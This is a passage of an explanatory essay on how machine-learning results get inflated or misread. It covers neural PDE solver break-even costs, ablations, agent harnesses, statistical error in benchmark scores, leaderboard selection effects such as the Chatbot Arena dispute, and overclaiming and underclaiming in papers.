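A faster network may still fail to save any time, because its developers first have to generate training data and train it. McGreivy and Hakim therefore recommend reporting N, the number of times someone must use the network before it pays for itself:

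N = (C_data + C_train) / (t_solver − t_network)

The ratio is the time spent on data and training divided by the time each use saves over a solver of equal accuracy.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, calculated the break-even point for an application in the original Fourier neural operator paper. Data and training took about 12 hours. At the published times of 2.2 seconds per use for the solver and 0.005 for the network, the network must be used about 20,000 times before it saves time overall. The application needed 30,000 uses, which took about 18 hours with the solver and 12 with the network, including data and training, so the overall speedup was 1.5-fold rather than 440-fold. If the network were only seven times as fast as a solver of equal accuracy, as in the re-run, it would save 0.03 seconds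 per use and need about 1.4 million uses to break even.

### Were the test problems too easy?

The re-runs used simple problems, for which standard solvers have been refined for decades. Johannes Brandstetter, whose work was among the ten re-runs, had co-founded a company that sells AI-driven physics simulations. In his published response, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), he acknowledged that fair comparison is difficult and called for stronger benchmark problems. He has also argued that machine learning might do better on complex industrial applications.

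Later work partly supports him. *Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2026) turned N into a standard measure and applied it to eight models, running the networks and the solvers on the same kind of hardware. On simple periodic flows, the networks typically needed hundreds of thousands of uses to break even. On flows past several obstacles, they needed only a few thousand. Making the standard solver just 10% faster on the obstacle problems sharply increased its error, so it could not save much time there. As the problems became harder, the networks broke even sooner, but their errors also grew.

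A finer grid alone does not give the network an advantage over a solver. Huang and colleagues timed the Fourier neural operator on a standard problem about fluid seeping through porous material. Trained on 1,000 solutions, it saved time overall only after about 31,000 uses on a 64-by-64 grid and 920,000 on a 512-by-512 grid. The finer grid made the network slower and left its error almost unchanged, so a solver on a coarse grid could still match its accuracy, whereas a coarse solver could not match the network on the obstacle flows.

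In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) gave the networks a further advantage by leaving out the computation needed for training. On all three of their problems, the networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy, and the standard solvers did better at high accuracy. On the seepage problem, the network was slightly faster than the solver on ordinary processors, and a GPU made it about ten times faster still, but the solver ran on only one processor core. Doubling the training data from 4,000 to 8,000 examples reduced the network's error only from 0.56% to 0.49%.

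Papers still report large speedups. *FD-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave every network the same tuning budget and reported that one type ran 10 to 48 times faster than standard solvers on Burgers' equation. Its baseline was a spectral solver, but McGreivy and Hakim recommend a different kind when that equation produces shocks. When they re-ran the comparison behind the thousandfold claim, they replaced a spectral solver with a shock-capturing one. The *FD-Bench* result needs the same check before anyone can say how much of the speedup comes from the network.

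Some papers now report unfavourable results about their own methods. *KernelOnet* (2026) reports that its network breaks even after 580 uses in one case and never does in others, because the standard solver is faster. Other papers focus on comparison with standard methods. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) reports that a learned method built on a standard solver was about ten times as accurate as the Fourier neural operator.

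Which model wins can also depend on the benchmark. Huang and colleagues compared published results for the Fourier neural operator and U-Net, a rival network. The operator won all 11 tasks in one collection, 43% in another and 20% in a third. In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues offer standard scoring on hidden test sets, with 18 models already tuned, and publish how many times each team has submitted. None of these studies repeats McGreivy and Hakim's count, so they do not show whether weak baselines have become less common.

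### Which change made the difference?

Beating a strong baseline can show that a new method is better without showing why. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that authors often combine many changes but skip the ablation that would show which ones matter. Readers may then think all the changes are necessary. The authors also appear to have done more work than they did, even though they left out the experiments that would explain the result.

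Suppose the hospital's developers release a second version of their model, and its accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94.5%. They redesigned the network, changed how missing blood values are filled in, and spent longer tuning the settings, but their announcement credits the new design. They run an ablation, undoing one change at a time. The model still scores 94.5% with the old design or the old way of filling in missing values, but drops to 92.5% with the old settings. Applying only the new tuning to the first version also gives 94.5%, so the tuning produced the whole gain and the hospital could have kept the simpler network.

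Removing one part at a time can mislead when the parts affect each other. Suppose another update has only two changes, A and B, and again raises accuracy from 92.5% to 94.5%. The developers might find either of these patterns:

| Version | A and B help only together | Either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| A only | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| B only | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Both changes | 94.5% | 94.5% |

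Suppose a new version of a model has a larger network and more training data, and scores two points higher than the old version. The larger network may help only with more data, and the extra data may help only if the network is large enough to learn from it. Adding either change alone to the old version would then make that change look useless. Removing either from the new version would lower the score by two points, which would make each look responsible for the whole gain. If instead either change is enough to produce the gain, removing one at a time won't lower the score, and the developers may conclude that neither matters. They would lose the full two points if they then removed both.

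Developers can measure how far the effect of one change depends on the other by testing all four versions:

I = s(A and B) − s(A) − s(B) + s(neither)

Here *s* is the score of each version. *I* is zero when the effects add up, +2 points when the changes help only together, and −2 points when either one alone gives the full gain.

Wang and colleagues split published fluid models into parts and swapped one part at a time. On compressible flow, they found that the better way to represent the flow in space, self-attention or Fourier, depended on how the model handled time. When the models predicted each moment from the one before, self-attention had the lower error, 0.071 against 0.102. When the models used a window of several earlier moments, Fourier had the lower error, 0.268 against 0.458.

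Testing every combination of ten changes takes 1,024 versions of a model, whereas removing the changes one at a time takes only ten versions beyond the full model. For a large model, even one extra training run may cost too much. Each reduced version also needs its own tuning. If developers keep the settings that suited the full model, they create another weak baseline and exaggerate the value of the part they removed.

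Lipton and Steinhardt consider ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. Authors can also learn a great deal by reading a model's errors or testing whether it still performs well on altered inputs.

### The software around an AI agent

When an AI agent's score improves, the cause may lie outside the model. An agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies instructions and tools and controls what information stays available to the model, how long it can work and what happens when a step fails. A published coding score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

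In the first days of September 2026, four companies released models and reported scores on DeepSWE, a test of AI programming. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The companies had not tested the four models in a single controlled experiment, although the figures look like a leaderboard.

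Each company ran its own model and took many of its competitors' scores from elsewhere. Google says in its method notes that it generally used the scores other companies reported for their own models, and that its DeepSWE comparisons come from a public leaderboard. Meta took its competitors' DeepSWE scores from the same leaderboard. Whole rows of numbers in OpenAI's table match Anthropic's, which Marie takes as strong evidence of copying.

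Marie accepts quoting a published score if the source is clear and the conditions match. This can even be fairer than running a competitor's model in an unfamiliar harness. But a company may test its own model with the newest harness, careful tuning and the highest reasoning setting, and compare it with rivals' older scores from lower settings.

Companies can report very different scores for the same model. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its older model Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 led in both tables, but its lead was about half as large in Meta's. Marie suspects that the two companies used different benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring. In an earlier experiment, a harness called SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points. That is more than the spread of the four DeepSWE launch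 scores, which lie within 8 points of each other.

Two agent scores are comparable only if both tests use the same version of the tasks, the same scoring rules, the same policy on internet access and the same limits on time, text and computing. Testers must also handle crashes and timeouts the same way in both tests. The difference in scores can be attributed to the models only if they also had the same instructions, tools and harness.

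Systems being compared must also get the same number of attempts. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and the tester counts any success in three attempts, its expected score rises from 40% to 78%, since 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. But if it always solves the same 40% of the tasks and never the rest, extra attempts add nothing. Without knowing which case applies, a reader cannot convert a three-attempt score into a one-attempt score. *PDE-SHARP* (2025), which has language models write equation solvers, acknowledges such an imbalance. Its method could debug and refine its programs and pick the best of several, while the neural networks it was compared with could not. The paper therefore presents the results as promising, not as proof that the method is superior.

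Even a shared harness may suit one model better than another, because developers often design a harness around a particular model. Testers can instead let each company choose its own harness within the same budget. This compares complete products fairly, which may be what a buyer needs, but it cannot show which model is better.

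## Chance, selection and the claim of being best

Even if two models take the same uncontaminated test with the same harness and budget, one will usually score higher. A test contains only a sample of the possible questions, so a small lead may come from luck in which questions were included. The risk of mistaking luck for ability grows when someone tests many models and reports only the best, because the highest score probably reflects both.

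### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model would correctly answer a share p of all questions of a certain kind, and a benchmark asks n of them, chosen at random. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average and occurs with probability p, while a wrong one lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

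p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the questions are independent, their variances add up to np(1 − p) for the number of right answers. Accuracy is that number divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n². The standard error is the square root of this variance and measures how far a score typically lies from p:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Testers don't know a model's true success rate, p, so they estimate it with the observed score. On 500 questions, the standard error is 2.05 percentage points for a score of 70% and 2.01 for a score of 72%. If the two models answered separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the gap is √(2.05² + 2.01²), or 2.87 points. The two-point gap is only 0.7 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time. Researchers commonly require a gap of 1.96 standard errors, which equally good models exceed only 5%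 of the time.

The standard-error formula underestimates the error when questions come in groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong, so the test provides less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

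### Comparing answers question by question

Rival models usually answer the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison. Suppose both models get the same 335 of the 500 questions right. Only the higher-scoring model gets another 25 right, and only the lower-scoring model gets another 15 right, so the scores are 72% and 70% as before. If the models were equally good, each of these 40 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the lead after 40 tosses would have a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3 questions. The actual lead of 10 questions is about 1.6 standard errors, which is stronger evidence than before but still below the 1.96 threshold.

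Pairing helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared luck:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two models succeed and fail on the same questions. If the two models' answers had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 206 questions instead of 40, and the gap would again be 0.7 standard errors.

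Models that disagree on only 40 of 500 questions are unusually alike. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p). By that rule, a typical pair at this level would disagree on about 105 questions, and a two-point lead would equal one standard error.

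Testers can also work backwards to find how many questions they need. To detect a true gap of δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the paired difference on one question. For a gap of three points, Miller arrives at 969 questions, but this assumes that testers know each model's average score on every question exactly. If each model answers every question only once, and its answers vary as much as in another of Miller's examples, the formula gives about 3,900.

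### What a random seed adds

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. A random seed is the number that starts the sequence of random choices. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes tests of nine models with 20 seeds each. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a model's accuracy varied by up to 15% depending on the seed. On such a short test, one more correct answer raises the score by more than three points.

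Training involves random choices too, such as the network's initial state and the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model, changing only the random seed, and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that the initial state, the sample of data and the choice of hyperparameters all markedly affect results. A claim that one training method beats another therefore needs several training runs of each.

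Repeated runs can't replace the standard error, however, because they use the same questions every time. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness and get 50 and 52 right. A new seed would change nothing, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. The total variance has two parts:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's answers

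Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the variance between answers to the same question, but this is often the larger part of the total variance. Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison on the 164 tasks of HumanEval needs a gap of about 11 points to be convincing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### The best of ten equal models

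These calculations assume that the testers chose the two models before seeing any scores. Suppose instead that a company trains ten variants, all with a true accuracy of 70%, tests each on its own 500 questions and announces the best result. Each score is correct on average, but the highest of the ten is not. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the centre. The company should therefore expect to announce

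70% + 1.54 × 2.05 = 73.2%

although none of its variants is better than 70%. The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, to 1.87 standard errors for twenty and 2.25 for fifty.

If all the variants answer the same questions, the excess is smaller, because an easy set of questions raises all ten scores together. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is 1.54 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors. For the two models that disagreed on 40 questions, the correlation is about 0.8. Ten variants this similar would produce an excess of 1.4 points instead of 3.2.

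A leaderboard selects winners in the same way, even if every company submits only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated this "winner's curse" on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The largest error was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Halving the error takes about four times as many tasks.

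Two entries shared the lead on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 with 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues consider 0.9 points too high. They could not clearly separate the top 13 of the 173 entries. The record had risen 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. A new record of less than a point is therefore weak evidence of a better model. The seven small rises are not necessarily spurious, though, since the previous record holders were also winners and their scores were probably inflated too.

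Xu and colleagues also checked their correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 points after it. This bias comes from having too few tasks, not from leaked answers, so making a test private would not remove it.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

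Companies that test many variants of their own model add another round of selection. This became a public dispute in April 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a win depends on the difference between two models' strengths, θᵢ and θⱼ:

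P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They reported that a few companies could test many unreleased variants at once and publish only the score of the one they chose. Shortly before Meta released Llama 4, it had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

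To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them.

The identical copies each had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the 17-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred one of the variants. Picking a lucky copy misleads readers, but picking a variant that voters really prefer does not, as long as the company releases that variant.

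Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, made the same distinction in its reply and said that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that a simulation by Singh and colleagues mixed real differences with chance, and that its result depended on a variance the researchers chose. Their paper also reports this simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena simulated identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It says this bias disappears as new votes come in.

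The size of the bias depends on the number of votes. If the standard errors were as large as those of the two identical copies, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 21 points too high. New votes correct the bias only gradually. If the 3,000 early votes still count towards the score, 2,000 new ones reduce an 11-point bias to about 7 points.

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many variants as its system could handle, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It also promised that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before a release, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the unpublished scores. He argued that the public loses a useful sign of how well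 companies are doing if they can quietly withdraw weak variants. Singh and colleagues want every score to stay public, and suggest a limit of three private variants at a time.

Singh and colleagues also objected that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena leaderboard's data, which could help them tune their models to it. In an experiment, they trained a model with and without Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture. Arena answered that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by a language model, so the experiment does not show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

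Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Arena rejected the claim that open models account for only 8.8% of the leaderboard and gave the figure as 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. If models that publish their weights but not everything else are included, the estimates by Singh and colleagues add up to 38.6%. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

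### A catalogue of questionable practices

Publishing only the best of many variants is cherrypicking. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can make a result misleading or impossible to check. Most involve contamination, cherrypicking or misreporting.

Contamination can be indirect, as when a model is trained on text written by another model that had seen the test. Cherrypicking includes "nerfing", which means weakening a rival, for instance by tuning it less, and "hacking", which means choosing the test conditions after seeing the results. Researchers can also train a model with many random seeds and keep only the luckiest run. When Google launched Gemini, it compared a score from a majority vote over 32 answers with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without such a vote. The choice of testing software can also greatly affect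 scores. One model scored about 30% lower on the knowledge test MMLU under one program than under two others because of tiny differences in how they formatted the questions.

Misreporting includes publishing a single run without error bars, leaving out failed experiments and understating a model's size. For example, Google's Gemma-7B has 8.54 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), despite the "7B" in its name.

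Leech and colleagues think that 26 of the 44 practices could plausibly happen by accident. Some are also hard to avoid. Giving every model the same prompt may disadvantage a model that works better with a different one, but letting the prompts vary gives researchers another setting to choose after seeing the results. Their suggested remedies include logging every run and registering the analysis in advance, though registration is easier for an evaluation than for the design of a model. They don't estimate how common any of the practices are or how much they inflate scores overall.

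### Three checks on a claim to be the best

A method can also rank first because of a few datasets in a benchmark, even if its developers selected nothing. YongKyung Oh (2026) proposes three checks for this in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*. At six major AI conferences in 2025, between 20% and 41% of accepted papers mentioned the state of the art in their abstracts. Oh argues that readers take such a claim to mean not only that the method has a higher average, but also that it is noticeably better, wins on most tasks, and would keep its lead if the tasks changed slightly.

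Suppose that methods A and B have scores on k datasets, and that A has the higher average. Let δ be A's advantage on a dataset, which is negative where B does better. The effect size is the average advantage divided by its standard deviation across datasets:

d = mean(δ) / SD(δ)

The win rate is the share of datasets on which A does better:

WR = (number of datasets with δ > 0) / k

The breakdown point is the smallest share of datasets that someone would have to remove to erase A's lead:

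BP = (fewest removals that make mean(δ) ≤ 0) / k

A's lead fails a check if d is 0.2 or less, the win rate is 0.6 or less, or the breakdown point is 0.2 or less.

Suppose a new method is 12 points better than the old one on one dataset and 1 point worse on each of four others. Its average advantage is (12 − 4)/5, or 1.6 points, so it ranks first. The standard deviation of the differences is 5.8 points, so the effect size is 0.28, which passes the effect-size check. But the new method wins on only one dataset in five, a win rate of 0.2. Removing that dataset makes it 1 point worse on average, so the breakdown point is also 0.2. The method fails the win-rate and breakdown-point checks.

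*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two of about 57,000 votes (0.003%) from a Chatbot Arena dataset changed which model came first. The top two models were practically tied, and the researchers looked for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly have left the same model in first place.

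### How often leading models fail

Oh applied the checks to ten leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models (14 for the forecasting benchmark). The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% to 75%:

| Leaderboard | Datasets or tasks | Failed on effect size | Failed on win rate | Failed on breakdown point | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (knowledge) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
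| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| TabArena (tables, numerical predictions) | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TabArena (tables, several classes) | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena (tables, two classes) | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
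| TSFM-Bench (forecasting, absolute error) | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting, squared error) | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

The rows cover only seven benchmarks, because Oh split TabArena into three and scored TSFM-Bench in two ways. The two forecasting rows use the same models and data, but one squares the errors, so a few very bad forecasts can dominate its average. Failures were also most common near the top of the rankings. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the ten best models failed a check, compared with 20% among the best 60.

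Oh calls the thresholds lenient and points out that Bouthillier and colleagues recommended a win probability of at least 0.75, although their figure concerns repeated trials rather than different datasets. If a method's advantages across many datasets follow a bell curve, the breakdown check is stricter than the win-rate check, requiring an effect size above about 0.35 rather than 0.25. This may be why the breakdown check produced the most failures on eight of the ten leaderboards. When Oh lowered the win-rate threshold to 0.5, the share of failing pairs still ranged from 35% to 75%. Oh also claims that the share stays above 50% under the most lenient thresholds, but the paper's table shows five leaderboards below that.

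The checks don't replace a test of statistical significance, which most benchmarks still omit. On the speech leaderboard, which has eight datasets, 54% of pairs passed all three checks, but a standard test found a significant difference in only 9%. Many of these leads could be due to chance. Adding datasets reduces the standard error of the average, but it can't be expected to raise the pass rate, because a method that wins on 55% of tasks will still win on about 55% of them when there are ten times as many.

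Oh accepts that averages help people find good models, but not that they justify a general claim of superiority. Someone who picks a model as a chemistry tutor by its average over the 57 subjects of MMLU, for example, may get one that is weak in chemistry.

The average is more useful to a buyer the more closely the buyer's work resembles the benchmark. In the example with five datasets, a buyer whose work is spread evenly over the five kinds of task should choose the new method, even though it loses on four of them. If a share w of the work resembles the dataset with the 12-point advantage, the buyer gains 12w points there and loses 1 − w points elsewhere. The new method is therefore better only if that kind of task makes up more than one thirteenth (about 8%) of the work. Buyers can work this out only if developers publish the result for each dataset along with the average.

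## Words that say more, or less, than the evidence

Researchers can compare two methods fairly, find a clear winner and still overstate the result. Lipton and Steinhardt describe four such habits in machine-learning papers: crediting gains to the wrong cause, presenting speculation as explanation, using impressive mathematics that doesn't support the claim, and choosing misleading terms.

### Speculation presented as explanation

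Their main example of speculation is batch normalization, a training technique that Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015. A deep network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Developers train it on small batches of examples. Batch normalization takes each of these numbers, subtracts its average over the batch, μ, and divides by its standard deviation, σ:

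x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

The network then rescales and shifts the result by amounts it learns. Networks with batch normalization usually train faster and more reliably, and the technique soon became standard.

In 2015, Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the success of batch normalization to reducing "internal covariate shift". Whenever training adjusts one layer, the inputs to the next layer change, so each layer has to keep adapting to the others. Batch normalization was supposed to help by keeping the inputs stable. Lipton and Steinhardt object that the 2015 paper presents this explanation as technical fact without defining how to measure the change. Other researchers then repeated it as established knowledge. *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) still introduces internal covariate shift as "a known issue".

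By then the explanation had failed a direct test. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalization. The average and spread of the noise changed at every training step, so the layers' inputs were less stable than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized one without noise, and much better than the one without normalization.

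Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader definition of the shift. Training adjusts a layer using its gradient, G. They recalculated this gradient after updating all the earlier layers, called the result G′, and measured the shift as the size of the difference, ‖G − G′‖. Networks with batch normalization often had a larger shift by this measure but still trained better.

Santurkar and colleagues propose instead that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the network's weights change, so training can safely take larger steps. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that part of the benefit comes from adjusting the length and direction of the weights separately. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts that internal covariate shift may exist, but points out that the idea is hard to disprove because it is so vague. The experiments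 are strong evidence against the original explanation, but they don't establish a replacement. Batch normalization still works, and the experiments don't cast doubt on that.

Authors can share a hunch without misleading readers if they label it as one. Dropout is a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced it for confining a comparison with sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation".

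### Mathematics that doesn't support the claim

When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations because reviewers find them convincing. Lipton and Steinhardt's best-known example of where this leads is the paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training. The paper had strong experiments but also included a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, in which the error forms a single bowl. The theorem was wrong, and even a correct version would have had little bearing on Adam's main use, because training neural networks is not a convex problem.

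The proof was wrong. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues described simple convex problems on which Adam heads for the worst answer. In one version, Adam has to choose a number x between −1 and 1, and the slopes it sees are 3, −1, −1, repeated indefinitely. They add up to +1 per round, so x should go down to −1. But Adam divides each slope, g, by the square root of a running average of squared slopes, v:

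step = −g / √v, where v = β × (previous v) + (1 − β) × g²

With β = 0.1, the average follows the latest slope closely. The large slope produces a downward step of about 1.05, while the two small ones produce upward steps of about 0.76 and 0.97. Each round therefore raises x by about 0.68 times the learning rate, until x reaches 1.

Developers usually set β to 0.999, which makes the running average almost constant within a round, so Adam solves this problem correctly. But for any fixed β, Reddi and colleagues could construct a problem on which Adam fails. In 2022 Yushun Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem first and proved that, under certain assumptions, Adam gets close to a point where the error levels off if β is large enough for that problem. Adam remained one of the most widely used training methods throughout. The faulty theorem had made the original paper look more rigorous, but the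 experiments justified using the method.

### Terms that mislead

A technical name can suggest an ability that nobody has tested. Lipton and Steinhardt list methods called "curiosity" and "fear", and parts of models called "thought vectors" and "consciousness prior". Once such a name has a technical meaning, later authors must either use it and mislead some readers or replace it and confuse others.

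Researchers also give new meanings to terms that already have precise ones. In statistics, "covariate shift" means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. A hospital would see this if its patients became older but the signs of illness at each age did not change. Ioffe and Szegedy used the term for any change in the distribution of inputs to a neural network layer. By 2018 their paper was the first result in a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift".

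Other words have several meanings. Lipton and Steinhardt call these "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's term, and give "interpretability" and "generalization" as examples. In the narrow sense, a model generalizes if it does well on test cases like those it was trained on. In everyday use, the word suggests that the model will also work on a different population or in real conditions. A model built at one hospital can generalize in the narrow sense and still fail at another, so a reader who has the everyday sense in mind will overestimate it.

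### What "dermatologist-level" meant

A comparison with human experts can mislead in the same way. In a 2017 paper, Andre Esteva and colleagues claimed "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer" after comparing their classifier with at least 21 dermatologists. Both were given single images of skin growths that a biopsy had already identified. One task was to tell the most common skin cancers from one kind of harmless growth, and another was to tell melanomas from ordinary moles. The dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the growth or reassure the patient. The classifier performed about as well as the dermatologists, and better than many of them.

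The comparison tested a narrower task than diagnosis because it used images of biopsied growths. A growth gets a biopsy only if someone considers it worth testing, so the comparison left out most of the growths a dermatologist sees and dismisses. The test images also came from the same sources as the training images.

The dermatologists were also working under unusual conditions. In a clinic, they can examine the rest of the skin, touch the growth, ask how long it has been there, and compare it with the patient's other moles. They also have to notice the growth themselves and consider many possible diseases, not just two. Esteva and colleagues acknowledged that dermatologists rely on more than the appearance of a single growth, but their title doesn't reflect this.

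### Rewriting a claim

Readers can check a claim by rewriting it to name the task, the data, the comparison and the conditions, then seeing how much of the original claim remains. A recent claim about forecasting is a good one to check this way. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites two contests, and the results of a third came out twelve days later. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how bots did against professionals on Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

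Before: "AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance at traditional forecasting questions."

In Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, a team of the top ten bots scored 0.26 points per question less than a team of ten professional forecasters, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

This contest's results do not support the word "beat", and they support "not clearly different" rather than "equal". The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could be better by about 6 points per question. The claim about "AI forecasters" applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 scored 12 points less than the professionals. "Top human performance" is doubtful too, because four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

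Alexander's own two sources are somewhat more favourable. On ForecastBench, AI reached "parity" in July, which de Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* as being statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans. In the Metaculus Cup, a bot was leading on August 20 with 661 points to the best human's 621. Alexander also limits the claim to "traditional" questions. Nobody yet knows how well AI handles conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

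The remaining result is still impressive. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points per question behind the professionals. Someone who dismissed the headline and still cited that gap would now understate how well the bots perform. De Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, has changed his mind.

### The opposite error

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman warns that researchers reacting to hype often understate what language systems can do by describing their failures too broadly. They may cite an old or weak model's failure as evidence of what current models can't do.

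Bowman's examples include a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test. The average score of 16 systems dropped from 75% to 36%. Later systems did much better, but researchers kept citing the result as if it described the technology in general. Bowman thinks that researchers who deny abilities people can see for themselves lose credibility when they warn about real problems, such as biased software for screening job applicants. He also thinks such claims leave society less prepared for more capable systems. A report of a failure therefore needs the same details as a report of a success, along with the name and date of the model.

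### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, started the most public argument about understatement in June 2025. The study tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

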